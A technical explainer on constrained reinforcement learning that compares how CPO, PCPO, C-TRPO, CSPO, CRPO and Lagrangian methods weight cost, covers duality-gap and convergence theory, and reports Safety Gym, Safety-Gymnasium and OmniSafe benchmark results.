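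### Where the equality fails

**Euclidean projection.** PCPO's Euclidean version multiplies the reward gradient by $H^{-1}$ but not the cost gradient. When the projection is active, its update is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\kappa_0}\,H^{-1}\left(g-\frac{v+\kappa_0c}{a^Ta}\,Ha\right).$$

This subtracts a multiple of $Ha$, which usually points in a different direction from $a$. If $H$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1 and $a=(1,1)$, then $Ha=(4,1)$. The update weights the first parameter's cost four times as heavily as the second's, although increasing either parameter raises the cost at the same rate. The Euclidean version can therefore stop at a policy where no weighted sum would stop. The equality holds again if $Ha$ points in the same direction as $a$, as it does when $H$ is the identity matrix.

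When CPO's line search shortens a step, the direction stays the same, so it is still a weighted-sum step with the same $\lambda$, although that $\lambda$ was the solution for the full length. CPO's search also checks the predicted cost, while a Lagrangian version of TRPO checks only the summed objective and the KL limit, so the two methods can compute the same step and end up with different policies. If CPO rejects every length it tries, the policy doesn't change.

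CPO also runs the conjugate gradient method on $g$ and $a$ separately, whereas a Lagrangian method runs it once on $g-\lambda a$. If conjugate gradient stops after a few iterations, the two updates can differ slightly.

Versions of PPO-Lagrangian that clip the reward and cost terms separately no longer follow a weighted sum after the first gradient step on a batch. Once the shortcut from the PPO-Lagrangian example is more than 1.2 times as likely as it was before the update, only its cost term counts, so the cost weight for that sample is effectively infinite. The weight is effectively zero if the shortcut becomes less than 0.8 times as likely, because the cost term then drops out. The weight therefore varies between samples, but it depends on how far the update has already shifted each action's probability, not on how dangerous the state is.

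### C-TRPO: a budget inside the distance measure

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, drop the separate cost limit and build the budget into the trust region. Their method, constrained trust region policy optimization (C-TRPO), measures the size of an update by

$$D_C = D_{KL}+\beta\,\big[\phi(m-q)-\phi(m)+\phi'(m)\,q\big].$$

Here $m=-c$ is the room left under the budget, $q$ is the predicted change in cost, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. The experiments use $\phi(x)=x\log x$ and $\beta=1$. If $m=10$, a step predicted to raise the cost by 5 adds 1.53 to the distance, and one predicted to lower it by 5 adds 1.08. A step predicted to exceed the budget has infinite distance, so the trust region contains only policies whose predicted costs are within it.

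C-TRPO then maximizes reward within this region as TRPO would. At first sight there is no cost weight anywhere, since the objective contains only reward. But the algorithm also replaces the new distance with its curvature at the current policy, and the paper's appendix derives the matrix that results. With $x\log x$ it is

$$H_C = H+\frac{\beta}{m}\,aa^T.$$

The added term has rank one, which means that it responds to movement in only one direction, along the cost gradient. A standard formula for inverting such a matrix gives

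$$H_C^{-1}g = H^{-1}(g-\lambda a),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\beta v}{m+\beta w}.$$

So C-TRPO's step inside the budget is also a weighted sum. In the two-parameter example, the weight is 0.25 when the room is 2 and 0.4 when the room is 0.5, and it approaches 0.5 at the boundary, the same value as for CPO and PCPO. By contrast, CPO's weight is still zero when the room is 2. C-TRPO gives up a little reward early to approach the budget more slowly. Milosevic and colleagues attribute CPO's tendency to oscillate partly to its constraint taking effect only near the boundary.

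The formula can also make $\lambda$ negative, which no Lagrangian method does. This happens when $v$ is negative, meaning that the reward step would lower the cost. With $g=(-1,0)$ and a room of 2, the weight is −0.25 and the step points along $(-0.75,0.25)$. The policy still becomes safer, but less so than if the algorithm had ignored cost. This is because the curvature penalizes movement in both directions along the cost gradient, without the asymmetry of the full distance.

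Using the curvature also complicates the paper's result that C-TRPO approaches CPO as $\beta$ goes to zero, because the proof uses the full distance. In the formula for $\lambda$, shrinking $\beta$ while the policy is under budget sends the weight to zero, which gives the plain TRPO step. At an excess of −0.5 this step is $(1,0)$, and the line search would have to shorten it to at most $(0.5,0)$ to stay within the budget. CPO takes $(0.91,-0.41)$ and gains almost twice as much reward as the shortened step. This difference matters little at the recommended $\beta$ of 1.

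Estimation errors can still push the policy over budget, where the new distance is undefined. C-TRPO then takes the same cost-only recovery step as CPO, but it does so after any violation, including small ones that CPO would correct while still optimizing reward. It keeps recovering until the cost falls to a set fraction of the budget, 80% in the experiments, so it has to keep a yes-or-no record of whether it is recovering. With a budget of 25, for example, a policy at a cost of 22 gets a reward update if it has stayed within budget and a cost-only update if it is recovering from a violation.

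### CSPO: a stored weight with an immediate correction

CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, starts from the Lagrangian side, with PPO-Lagrangian's running total plus a correction for policies over budget. The correction comes from the shortest parameter change that removes the excess, which under the straight-line approximation is

$$\Delta^*=-\frac{c}{\|a\|^2}\,a.$$

This is a Euclidean projection onto the budget, like the one in PCPO. CSPO doesn't apply it directly, because noisy gradients could make a full correction too aggressive. Instead it adds a penalty on the squared excess, scaled so that the penalty's gradient matches a fraction $\alpha$ of the correction. The total weight on cost becomes

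$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\frac{\alpha\,\max(0,c)}{\|a\|^2}.$$

(The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

Suppose the stored weight in the two-parameter example is 0.5 and the excess is 2. PPO-Lagrangian would use 0.5, which only stops the cost from rising further. CSPO would use 0.8 with $\alpha=0.3$, its setting for navigation tasks, and 1.35 with $\alpha=0.85$, its setting for walking and running robots. At $\alpha=1$ the weight would be 1.5, the same as PCPO's. PCPO's weight is also the sum of two terms, $v/w$, which keeps the cost constant, and a term proportional to the excess. PCPO calculates both terms from the current batch, while CSPO learns the first through its running total and calculates only the second.

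CSPO's correction resembles PCPO's projection more in direction than in size. With a learning rate of 0.001, one plain gradient step applies a thousandth of the intended correction, and CSPO takes a limited number of steps per batch. The correction strengthens the cost term relative to reward, but it doesn't make the update land on the boundary, which PCPO's projection is meant to do.

CSPO also recalculates the predicted excess at each gradient step. Its total weight can therefore fall within a single batch as the policy improves, though it is always the same for all states. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives PPO-Lagrangian. For tasks where the size of violations is unknown in advance, Belouadah and colleagues suggest setting $\alpha$ to the excess divided by the budget, up to a maximum of 1. For example, a cost of 35 under a budget of 25 gives an $\alpha$ of 0.4.

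The correction is zero for every feasible policy, so the original problem and CSPO's version have the same KKT points, as Belouadah and colleagues prove.

### CRPO: switching between reward and cost

Each update in constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO), an algorithm by Xu and colleagues, targets either reward or cost alone. CRPO estimates the current policy's cost and compares it with the budget plus a small tolerance. If the cost is below this threshold, it takes an ordinary step to increase reward; otherwise, it takes one to reduce cost. If there are several budgets, it picks any one that the policy violates and reduces the corresponding cost. The steps can come from TRPO, PPO or another standard method.

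Each CRPO update gives the cost gradient a weight of either zero or infinity, but the average of many updates comes close to using an intermediate weight. In the example, a reward step of $(1,0)$ adds 1 to the cost, and a cost step of $(-0.71,-0.71)$ removes 1.41. To hold the cost near the threshold, about 59% of the updates must be reward steps and 41% cost steps. If the gradients stay the same, the average update is $(0.29,-0.29)$. It points along $g-0.5a$, as CPO's step does at the boundary, but is about 40% as long because the two kinds of step partly cancel.

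Xu and colleagues emphasize how quickly CRPO switches. Once the policy meets the threshold, the next update targets reward again, without waiting for a stored weight to fall. They prove that, with natural gradient steps, both the shortfall in reward and the constraint violation shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ updates, so a hundred times as many updates would cut each to a tenth. For policies that use function approximation, they cite an earlier primal-dual result in which the violation shrinks only as $1/T^{1/4}$, so the same increase in updates would cut it to about a third. The CRPO guarantee covers a policy drawn at random from those that received reward updates, so it need not hold for the last policy in a run.

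### The methods side by side

In the table, "near the budget" means that the policy is feasible but an ordinary reward step would break the limit.

| Method | Memory of past violations | Weight well under budget | Weight near the budget | Weight over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Running total | Stored $\lambda$, falling toward 0 | Stored $\lambda$ | Stored $\lambda$, rising |
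| CPO | None | 0 | Keeps predicted cost at the budget | Higher, or infinite if no step is enough |
| PCPO, KL projection | None | 0 | Keeps predicted cost at the budget | Rises in proportion to the excess |
| PCPO, Euclidean projection | None | 0 | No equivalent weight in general | No equivalent weight in general |
| C-TRPO | Whether it is recovering | Small, usually positive | Approaches $v/w$ | Infinite until cost is low enough |
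| CSPO | Running total | Stored $\lambda$, falling toward 0 | Stored $\lambda$ | Stored $\lambda$ plus the correction |
| CRPO | None | 0 | 0 | Infinite beyond the tolerance |

A single recorded update would often not distinguish these methods, since a weight of 0.5 could come from CPO, PCPO or a running total that happens to be right. Stopping training and resuming it from only the saved policy and critics would show which methods rely on a stored weight. CPO and PCPO would continue as before, because they recalculate their weights from each new batch. PPO-Lagrangian would lose its weight. If the weight restarted from zero with the policy at the cost limit, the next updates would optimize reward alone, and the cost would rise until the running total had built up again.

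## Where training ends: constrained optima and weighted-sum optima

At the right cost weight, a boundary update and a Lagrangian update are usually the same step. Fixing that weight and using ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize reward minus weighted cost gives the correct value for the highest reward the budget allows, but it can produce the wrong policy.

### Why the best values match

For a fixed weight $\lambda$, let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies:

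$$D(\lambda)=\max_\pi\,\big[J(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big].$$

A feasible policy has a cost of at most $d$, so the second term cannot lower its total. For every weight $\lambda$, $D(\lambda)$ is therefore an upper bound on the reward of any feasible policy. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and the best feasible reward.

Nonconvex problems often have a positive duality gap. CMDPs seem to be nonconvex, because averaging two policies' action probabilities doesn't necessarily average their expected rewards. Suppose an agent earns 1 only if it turns left at two junctions in a row. Always turning left earns 1 and always turning right earns 0, but turning left with probability 0.5 at each junction earns 0.25 on average, not 0.5.

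*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero anyway. The proof assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that at least one policy stays strictly under budget (Slater's condition). The agent must also be free to choose any action probabilities in each state.

Their proof averages visit frequencies instead of action probabilities. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Expected reward and cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so averaging the shares of two policies averages their rewards and costs exactly. Some policy always produces the averaged shares:

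$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}.$$

In the junction example, this policy turns left at the first junction half the time. When it does, it always turns left at the second, because only the left-turning policy ever reaches it. It earns 0.5.

Suppose the best policies for budgets of 10 and 20 use their full budgets and earn rewards of 30 and 36. Averaging their visit frequencies gives a policy with a cost of 15 and a reward of 33, so the best reward at a budget of 15 is at least 33. The same averaging works for any two budgets, so the frontier $R(C)$, the highest return available at cost $C$, never falls below a straight line between two of its points. At any point on such a curve, some straight line touches the curve and never goes below it. If $\lambda$ is the slope of this line at the budget, no policy has a higher Lagrangian than the best feasible one, and the gap is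 zero. Slater's condition rules out a vertical line, which would need an infinite $\lambda$.

### One state and two actions

The theorem guarantees only that two numbers are equal, which can reveal little about the policy. One example is a task with a single state, where the agent makes one choice per episode. Action A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, action B has a reward and cost of 0, and the budget is 0.25. If the agent picks A with probability $p$, its expected reward and expected cost are both $p$. The best feasible policy picks A a quarter of the time and has an expected reward of 0.25.

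A weighted sum gives the agent $(1-\lambda)p$:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Best probability of A | $D(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 1 | any | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The minimum of $D$ is 0.25, which equals the best feasible reward. But at $\lambda=1$ the weighted sum is zero for every $p$, so always picking A scores the same as picking it a quarter of the time, even though its cost is four times the budget. At any other weight, the best policy either always picks A or never picks it.

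CPO can find the right policy here. If the trust region is large enough, the best step that meets the budget moves $p$ to about 0.25 from either 0.3 or 0.2. The cost weight is 1 in both cases and $g-\lambda a$ is zero, so CPO's usual formula for the step would divide zero by zero. This task is therefore an exception to the rule that the weight determines the direction of the step, and the excess alone determines where the policy moves.

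### The scalarization fallacy

*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that one can solve a CMDP by finding the best weight and then solving the resulting single-reward problem. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) warns against the same mistake.

Szepesvári (2020) explains why the shortcut fails in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. Every ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in a given state. In some CMDPs, including the one-state task, every optimal policy randomizes. Any weighted sum that ranks such a policy highest must therefore rank some deterministic policy equally high. The same is true of any single reward function on the same states and actions, so changing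 the formula that combines reward and cost at each step would not help.

He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each option a third of the time, Alice's expected winnings are the same whatever she plays. She should still randomize evenly, because Bob could change his strategy to exploit anything else. Alice corresponds to the policy and Bob to the cost weight. At the best weight, many policies tie for best, but only some of them remain best if the weight can change in response.

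With one budget and finitely many states and actions, the frontier is made of straight segments that meet at corners, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. A fixed weight usually selects a corner, but if the weight equals a segment's slope, all policies on that segment tie. Moskovitz and colleagues note that the shortcut still works well if the limit is close to the lowest or highest possible value. In the one-state task with a budget of 0.01, never picking A loses only 0.01 of reward.

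Paternain and colleagues' test was close to this exception. An agent on a grid could reach its goal by a short route over an unsafe bridge or a longer one over a safe bridge, and it had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm solved each weighted problem exactly, the duality gap vanished, and the agent learned to use the safe bridge. The exact optimal policy would use the unsafe bridge 1% of the time, which would hardly change the reward.

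The shortcut also works where the frontier curves. Suppose an agent chooses a speed $x$ between 0 and 1, with a reward of $2x-x^2$, a cost of $x$ and a budget of 0.25. With a weight of 1.5 on the cost, the only best speed is 0.25. Randomizing between slow and fast would earn less than a steady speed with the same average cost. Many robot tasks have continuous controls and may work like this. But Spoor and colleagues measured a nearly straight frontier in Point Button, which suggests continuous controls don't guarantee much curvature.

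### A task that no weighted sum can specify

The 2019 paper described the constrained and weighted problems as equivalent because both trace the same set of trade-offs. Two years later, the same four researchers published a counterexample. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that moves between a base and two regions it has to monitor. From the base, it must go to one of the regions. From a region, it can either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. (These requirements are minimums rather than budgets, which changes only the signs.)

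One optimal policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability in every state, and so spends a third of its time in each place. With a weighted-sum reward, the agent instead earns 1 per step at the base, $\lambda_1$ per step in the first region and $\lambda_2$ per step in the second. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the base every other step, which leaves only half the time for the two regions together. If $\lambda_1$ is above 1 and larger than $\lambda_2$, the best policy stays in the first region forever. If both weights are 1, every policy is optimal because every step earns the same reward.

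According to the paper's abstract, no linear combination of rewards can "induce" the desired policy. Formally, no weights make the policies that maximize the weighted sum exactly the same as the constrained optima. The desired policy can still maximize a weighted sum, as it does when both weights are 1, and the paper proves that every constrained optimum does so at the best weights. But other policies may maximize the same sum, including some that violate the constraints, and nothing in the sum favors the desired policy over them.

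The agent needs randomness partly because it has no memory. It could meet both requirements without random choices by repeating the cycle base, first region, first region, base, second region, second region, but it would have to remember where it is in the cycle. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by adding a form of memory: their policy takes as input the multipliers, which continue to change after training.

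### The average policy and the last policy

A Lagrangian method can do better than a fixed weight because it keeps adjusting its weight. Suppose the policy in the one-state task is always optimal for the current weight. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the agent always picks A, and the excess of 0.75 raises the weight. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent never picks A, and the excess of −0.25 lowers the weight a third as fast. Over a long run, "always A" is therefore the current policy a quarter of the time. The average policy over training is the constrained optimum, but the last policy is "always A" or "never A", depending on when training stops.

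Standard proofs for Lagrangian methods show that the average of the policies produced during training converges (average-iterate convergence). People usually deploy the last policy, so they need last-iterate convergence. Szepesvári simulated almost the same two-action task with gradual updates. The policy converged when it changed slowly and the weight changed quickly. When the speeds were reversed, the weight converged but the policy kept swinging between its extremes. He notes with surprise that nearly all papers on CMDP learning with two speeds change the policy quickly and the weight slowly.

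Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found similar swings when they trained a standard Lagrangian method on the monitoring task for 400,000 rollouts of 10 steps each. The agent alternated between leaving the first region at once and staying there. In one swing, the region's weight rose above 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy took about 8,000 more rollouts to switch because the agent had to relearn how to respond.

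The same behavior can occur in larger tasks. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot to keep its height below a limit. Within a single run, the robot alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground, but learning looked stable when averaged over several runs. Average results like those of Spoor and colleagues can hide such swings, since an average cost of 25 could come from policies that alternate between costs of 0 and 50.

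One way to use the average is to save every policy from training and draw one at random for each episode. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that this takes a lot of memory and meets the constraint only on average over the draws. In the one-state task, drawing a single policy and deploying it permanently would carry a 25% chance of getting an agent that always picks A. Moskovitz and colleagues say that averaging the network parameters instead is ineffective for deep networks.

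Another approach is to change the updates so that the swings die out. The Lagrangian of the one-state task is $0.25-xy$, where $x=p-0.25$ and $y=\lambda-1$. If both variables take plain gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, each step increases their distance from the optimum by about 0.5% until $p$ reaches 0 or 1. ReLOAD uses an "optimistic" gradient, which is twice the current gradient minus the previous one and eventually shrinks the distance by about 0.5% per step. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that optimistic updates converge in the last iterate for CMDPs, and that using them for only the policy or only the weight is not enough in some problems. A strong enough proportional term, as in PID rules, would also damp the swings in the one-state task.

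Such a run ends with $p=0.25$ and $\lambda=1$. Training with a fixed weight of 1 would not favor this policy over any other, because the gradient would be zero for every $p$. For the same reason, if someone froze the weight at the end of the run and continued training, nothing would bring the policy back after noise moved it.

### What an entropy bonus changes

Many algorithms add a bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy of the action probabilities. Entropy is zero for a deterministic policy and highest when all actions are equally likely. With a bonus of strength $\tau$, the agent in the one-state task maximizes

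$$(1-\lambda)\,p+\tau\,\big[-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)\big].$$

Setting the slope to zero gives a single best probability for each weight:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-1)/\tau}}.$$

For $\tau=0.1$, a weight of 0.9 gives 73%, a weight of 1 gives 50%, and a weight of 1.2 gives 12%. To get exactly 25%, the weight has to be $1+0.1\ln 3$, or about 1.11. Ordinary reinforcement learning with this fixed weight and bonus would end at the same policy as CPO.

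The bonus can also reduce reward. Suppose a third action has a reward of −0.1 and no cost. At a weight of about 1.08, the agent still picks A 25% of the time, but it picks the third action 20% of the time, and its reward falls from 0.25 to 0.23.

A smaller bonus reduces this loss but requires a more accurate weight. With $\tau=0.1$ in the two-action task, an error of 0.01 in the weight changes the probability of A from 25% to 23% or 27%. With $\tau=0.01$, the right weight is about 1.011, and the same error changes the probability to 11% or 48%. Lu and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. If the weight they find brings $D$ within $\Delta$ of its minimum, the bound on the constraint violation grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\Delta/\tau}$, and the bound on the lost reward has a further term proportional to $\tau$.

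Their algorithm follows the shortcut closely. It first searches for a good weight, improving the policy between changes, then fixes the weight and uses ordinary entropy-regularized reinforcement learning to train the policy that will be deployed. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the final error takes about 4 times as many policy-gradient evaluations if the algorithm solves each weighted problem accurately before changing the weight, and about 32 times as many if it takes only one policy step per weight change. The second figure falls to about 11 if the initial policy is already close to the best one for the initial weight. Unlike many earlier guarantees, the new ones do not assume that episodes can start in any state.

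Ding and colleagues had already proved last-iterate convergence for a method that adds entropy to the policy's objective and a quadratic penalty on the weight. With both terms, the problem has exactly one solution, and the policy and the weight can use the same step size. Training with a slightly stricter budget can then ensure that the last policy stays within the real budget.

Without an entropy bonus, a fixed weighted sum can single out policies at the corners and on the curved parts of the frontier, but not inside a straight segment. With the bonus, and if the agent can use any policy, each budget that meets Slater's condition has a weight that singles out a policy for it. The remaining errors come from the bonus and from the estimate of the weight.

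### What carries over to neural networks

A neural network can represent only some policies, and their reward-cost frontier can dip below a straight line between two of its points. Suppose the available policies have costs of 0, 10 and 20 and rewards of 0, 3 and 10. With a budget of 10, the middle policy is the best feasible one. Maximizing a weighted sum never yields it, because the highest-cost policy has the highest sum when the weight on cost is below 0.5 and the zero-cost policy has the highest sum when the weight is above 0.5. The lowest value of $D$ is 5, which is 2 more than the middle policy's reward. A method that enforces the budget directly could still end at the middle policy.

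Paternain and colleagues show that the damage is small if the network can imitate every policy closely. If, in each state, the differences between its action probabilities and those of the target policy add up to at most $\epsilon$, then the lowest value of $D$ falls short of the true optimum by at most

$$\big(B_R+\lambda B_C\big)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_R$ and $B_C$ are the largest possible reward and cost per step, and $\lambda$ is the best weight for a slightly stricter budget. If all three are 1, $\gamma$ is 0.995 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the shortfall is at most 4, compared with a maximum possible return of 200.

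Common networks for controlling robots don't meet this condition. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that these networks usually output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a bell curve. Such a policy cannot pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, because a bell curve centered between the two routes often steers the robot into the obstacle. A larger network does not help if its output is still a bell curve.

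The convergence result in the same paper also assumes that the learning algorithm gets close to the best policy for every weight. Policy gradient methods can get stuck at local optima, and the paper does not show that they avoid bad ones. The final bound concerns the value of $D$, so it doesn't guarantee that the last policy is feasible.

The newer last-iterate proofs cover only simple policies. Lu and colleagues study policies stored as tables, with one entry per state and action, and log-linear policies, which compute action probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features. For log-linear policies, the error from the limited features must shrink with the fourth power of the target error, so halving the target error requires a feature error 16 times smaller. Ding and colleagues' result for large problems also holds only up to such an error. For deep networks, the evidence that these methods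 converge comes from experiments.

### When the environment model is uncertain

The zero-gap theorem also assumes a single, fixed environment. A designer may know only that the probabilities of moving between states lie within some range, and may want a policy that meets its constraint in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gap can be positive in this case, even if the agent can use any ordinary policy.

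In one example, the agent earns 1 for each step in a home state but must visit a second state often enough. It can stay home or try to leave, and after a visit it always returns home. An attempt to leave succeeds with a probability between 25% and 75%. The worst case for reward is 75%, because the agent then spends more time away, and the worst case for the visit requirement is 25%. The Lagrangian therefore combines two values that cannot occur together in one environment.

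With a discount factor of 0.5 and a required discounted visit total of 0.1, the paper's formulas give a best feasible reward of 1.727, which the agent earns by trying to leave 42% of the time. The lowest value of $D$ is 1.755, so the gap is 0.027, or about 1.6%. (The paper's numerical example requires a total of 1, but no policy can guarantee more than about 0.22.) If the success probability were known, the reward and the visit total would always add up to 2, so the frontier would be a straight line and there would be no gap.

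Choosing randomly between whole policies would close this gap. Suppose the agent picks one of two policies before each episode. With 45% probability it tries to leave at every opportunity, and otherwise it stays home throughout. Its worst-case visit total is 0.1 and its worst-case reward is 1.755. In a known environment, some ordinary policy would produce the same visit frequencies as this mixture, but here the matching policy depends on the unknown success probability. Ma and colleagues mention an earlier paper's proof that there is no gap for a different set of allowed policies.

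They also point out that a positive gap does not prove that Lagrangian methods must fail. Their algorithm uses no multipliers and instead adapts CRPO's switching between reward and cost updates, using worst-case values and recording the best feasible policy so far. Its guarantee leaves an error proportional to how much the possible environments differ. An earlier version of the paper omitted this term, and the current version explains the correction.

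## Measured differences in benchmark tests

Theory does not establish which family of methods works better for neural networks, so they have to be compared experimentally. In the 2017 tests, CPO did better than a Lagrangian method. Two years later, in a larger comparison, Ray and colleagues found that Lagrangian methods did better than CPO.

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2019) introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks in which a robot (the simple Point, the wheeled Car or the four-legged Doggo) has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO kept safety costs near the set limit, while CPO exceeded it in nearly every task. Joshua Achiam co-wrote both this paper and the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, so bias toward a rival method is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

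Later results in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) agree. The paper compared three implementations of CPO and of TRPO-Lagrangian, including the code that OpenAI released with Safety Gym. The table gives the cost as a multiple of the budget of 25, so a value above 1 is a violation.

| Task | CPO: OpenAI | CPO: SafePO | CPO: RL-Safety-Algorithms | TRPO-Lag: OpenAI | TRPO-Lag: SafePO | TRPO-Lag: RL-Safety-Algorithms |
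|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Button | 3.65 | 1.75 | 3.30 | 0.78 | 1.08 | 0.63 |
| Car Goal | 2.49 | 1.63 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| Point Button | 3.01 | 1.61 | 3.25 | 0.92 | 1.29 | 0.87 |
| Point Goal | 1.99 | 1.10 | 2.05 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

CPO had the higher cost in all 12 comparisons. With OpenAI's code, it also had the higher reward in all four tasks, so part of its reward gain came from exceeding the cost limit.

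### Why CPO did worse than in 2017

Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO's update and suggested that their tasks were harder than the earlier ones. In the table, TRPO-Lagrangian stayed near the budget even though it also approximates the KL divergence by its curvature and relies on the conjugate gradient method. Unlike TRPO-Lagrangian, CPO uses a linear prediction of cost to set its weight, so errors in that prediction are a more likely cause.

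Such errors could keep CPO over the cost limit indefinitely. If CPO underestimates in every batch how much the next step will raise the cost, each update overshoots, and CPO keeps no record of past violations that could correct the bias. The Lagrange multiplier is a running total of violations, so it keeps rising as long as the measured cost is too high, whatever the reason. This explanation fits the results, but the comparison doesn't test it directly.

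The evidence that results depend on the task is stronger. CPO stayed within the budget in all six of Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit tasks but in only 8 of its 20 navigation tasks. Ji and colleagues link the larger swings in navigation to those tasks' randomness. A robot largely controls its own speed, but the number of hazards in its way depends partly on chance.

CPO's results also depend on the implementation. On the four tasks above, its average cost was 2.8 times the budget with OpenAI's code and 1.5 times with SafePO's. The 2017 experiments also used a padded cost, which gave the agent a signal before it did anything unsafe. The later benchmarks use the plain cost, and none of these comparisons tests how much padding would have helped CPO.

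### Results from SafePO and OmniSafe

Safety-Gymnasium extends Safety Gym with more robots and tasks, and its paper also introduced the SafePO library. The next table averages the paper's per-task results. A reward of 1 equals PPO's reward without a budget, and a cost of 1 again equals the budget.

| Method | Navigation: reward | Navigation: cost | Navigation: tasks within budget | Speed limit: reward | Speed limit: tasks within budget |
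|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.36 | 0.84 | 14 of 20 | 0.55 | 5 of 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.64 | 1.23 | 8 of 20 | 0.57 | 4 of 6 |
| CPO | 0.67 | 1.32 | 8 of 20 | 0.54 | 6 of 6 |
| PCPO | 0.40 | 1.17 | 9 of 20 | 0.45 | 6 of 6 |
| FOCOPS | 0.35 | 1.66 | 7 of 20 | 0.55 | 5 of 6 |
| CUP | 0.41 | 1.58 | 11 of 20 | 0.57 | 6 of 6 |

In the speed-limit tasks, every method except PCPO earned about the same reward. The methods differed much more in navigation, where PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the budget most often but earned little more than half of CPO's reward.

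Several of the same researchers helped develop another library, OmniSafe. Its *On-Policy Algorithms* lists results for 14 tasks after 10 million training steps with a cost budget of 25. The benchmark script uses five seeds. Each cell below gives return, then cost.

| Task | PPO, no budget | PPO-Lag | TRPO-Lag | CPO | PCPO | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 5,978 / 958 | 3,262 / 12.1 | 3,042 / 19.5 | 3,099 / 14.1 | 2,257 / 10.4 | 3,184 / 14.8 | 3,216 / 18.3 |
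| Car Goal | 33.4 / 58.1 | 13.3 / 21.7 | 27.0 / 26.8 | 25.5 / 43.3 | 21.6 / 38.4 | 15.2 / 31.7 | 6.1 / 36.1 |
| Car Button | 17.5 / 374 | 0.3 / 55.5 | −0.4 / 37.5 | 0.8 / 37.9 | 0.4 / 40.5 | 0.2 / 31.8 | 1.5 / 103 |
| Point Goal | 25.4 / 55.7 | 13.0 / 25.8 | 18.5 / 23.0 | 20.5 / 28.8 | 18.6 / 23.0 | 15.0 / 33.7 | 14.4 / 19.0 |
| Point Button | 27.0 / 152 | 4.6 / 20.8 | 6.9 / 31.2 | 4.0 / 40.0 | 2.7 / 49.4 | 5.9 / 38.2 | 3.5 / 39.6 |

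CPO met the budget in all six speed-limit tasks and in none of the eight navigation tasks. In Car Button, the agents trained by every method with a budget earned almost no reward and still exceeded the budget, so ranking them by return on that task means little.

OmniSafe's *Case Study* examines every training episode in four tasks and classifies the methods as "radical" or "conservative". It calls CPO and PPO-Lagrangian radical because both earned high rewards while their costs fluctuated a lot, especially PPO-Lagrangian's. It calls PCPO conservative, with lower rewards and costs than CPO.

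In the final results, PCPO earned less reward than CPO in 13 of the 14 tasks, but its cost was lower in only six, so its lower reward did not reliably come with a safer final policy. These results support only half of the description of PCPO, but they don't contradict it, because training episodes and final policies can differ. The paper that introduced PCPO had reported more reward than earlier methods.

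### How much the optimizer matters

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian differ in both how they enforce the constraint and which optimizer they use. CPO's optimizer is second-order, meaning it takes the curvature of the KL divergence into account, while PPO's is first-order and uses only gradients. Comparing each with TRPO-Lagrangian can separate the two effects, because TRPO-Lagrangian uses the same optimizer as CPO and enforces the constraint the same way as PPO-Lagrangian.

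In SafePO's navigation tasks, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian performed similarly, with rewards of 0.67 and 0.64 and costs of 1.32 and 1.23. Replacing TRPO with PPO in the Lagrangian method cut the reward to 0.36 and the cost to 0.84. In this benchmark, the choice of optimizer made a much larger difference than how the cost constraint was enforced.

Results on OmniSafe's eight navigation tasks are slightly different. CPO averaged a return of 7.8 at a cost of 40, and TRPO-Lagrangian averaged a return of 8.0 at a cost of 29, so with the optimizer held fixed, the Lagrangian method earned as much reward at a clearly lower cost. PPO-Lagrangian averaged a return of only 4.6 at a cost of 33.

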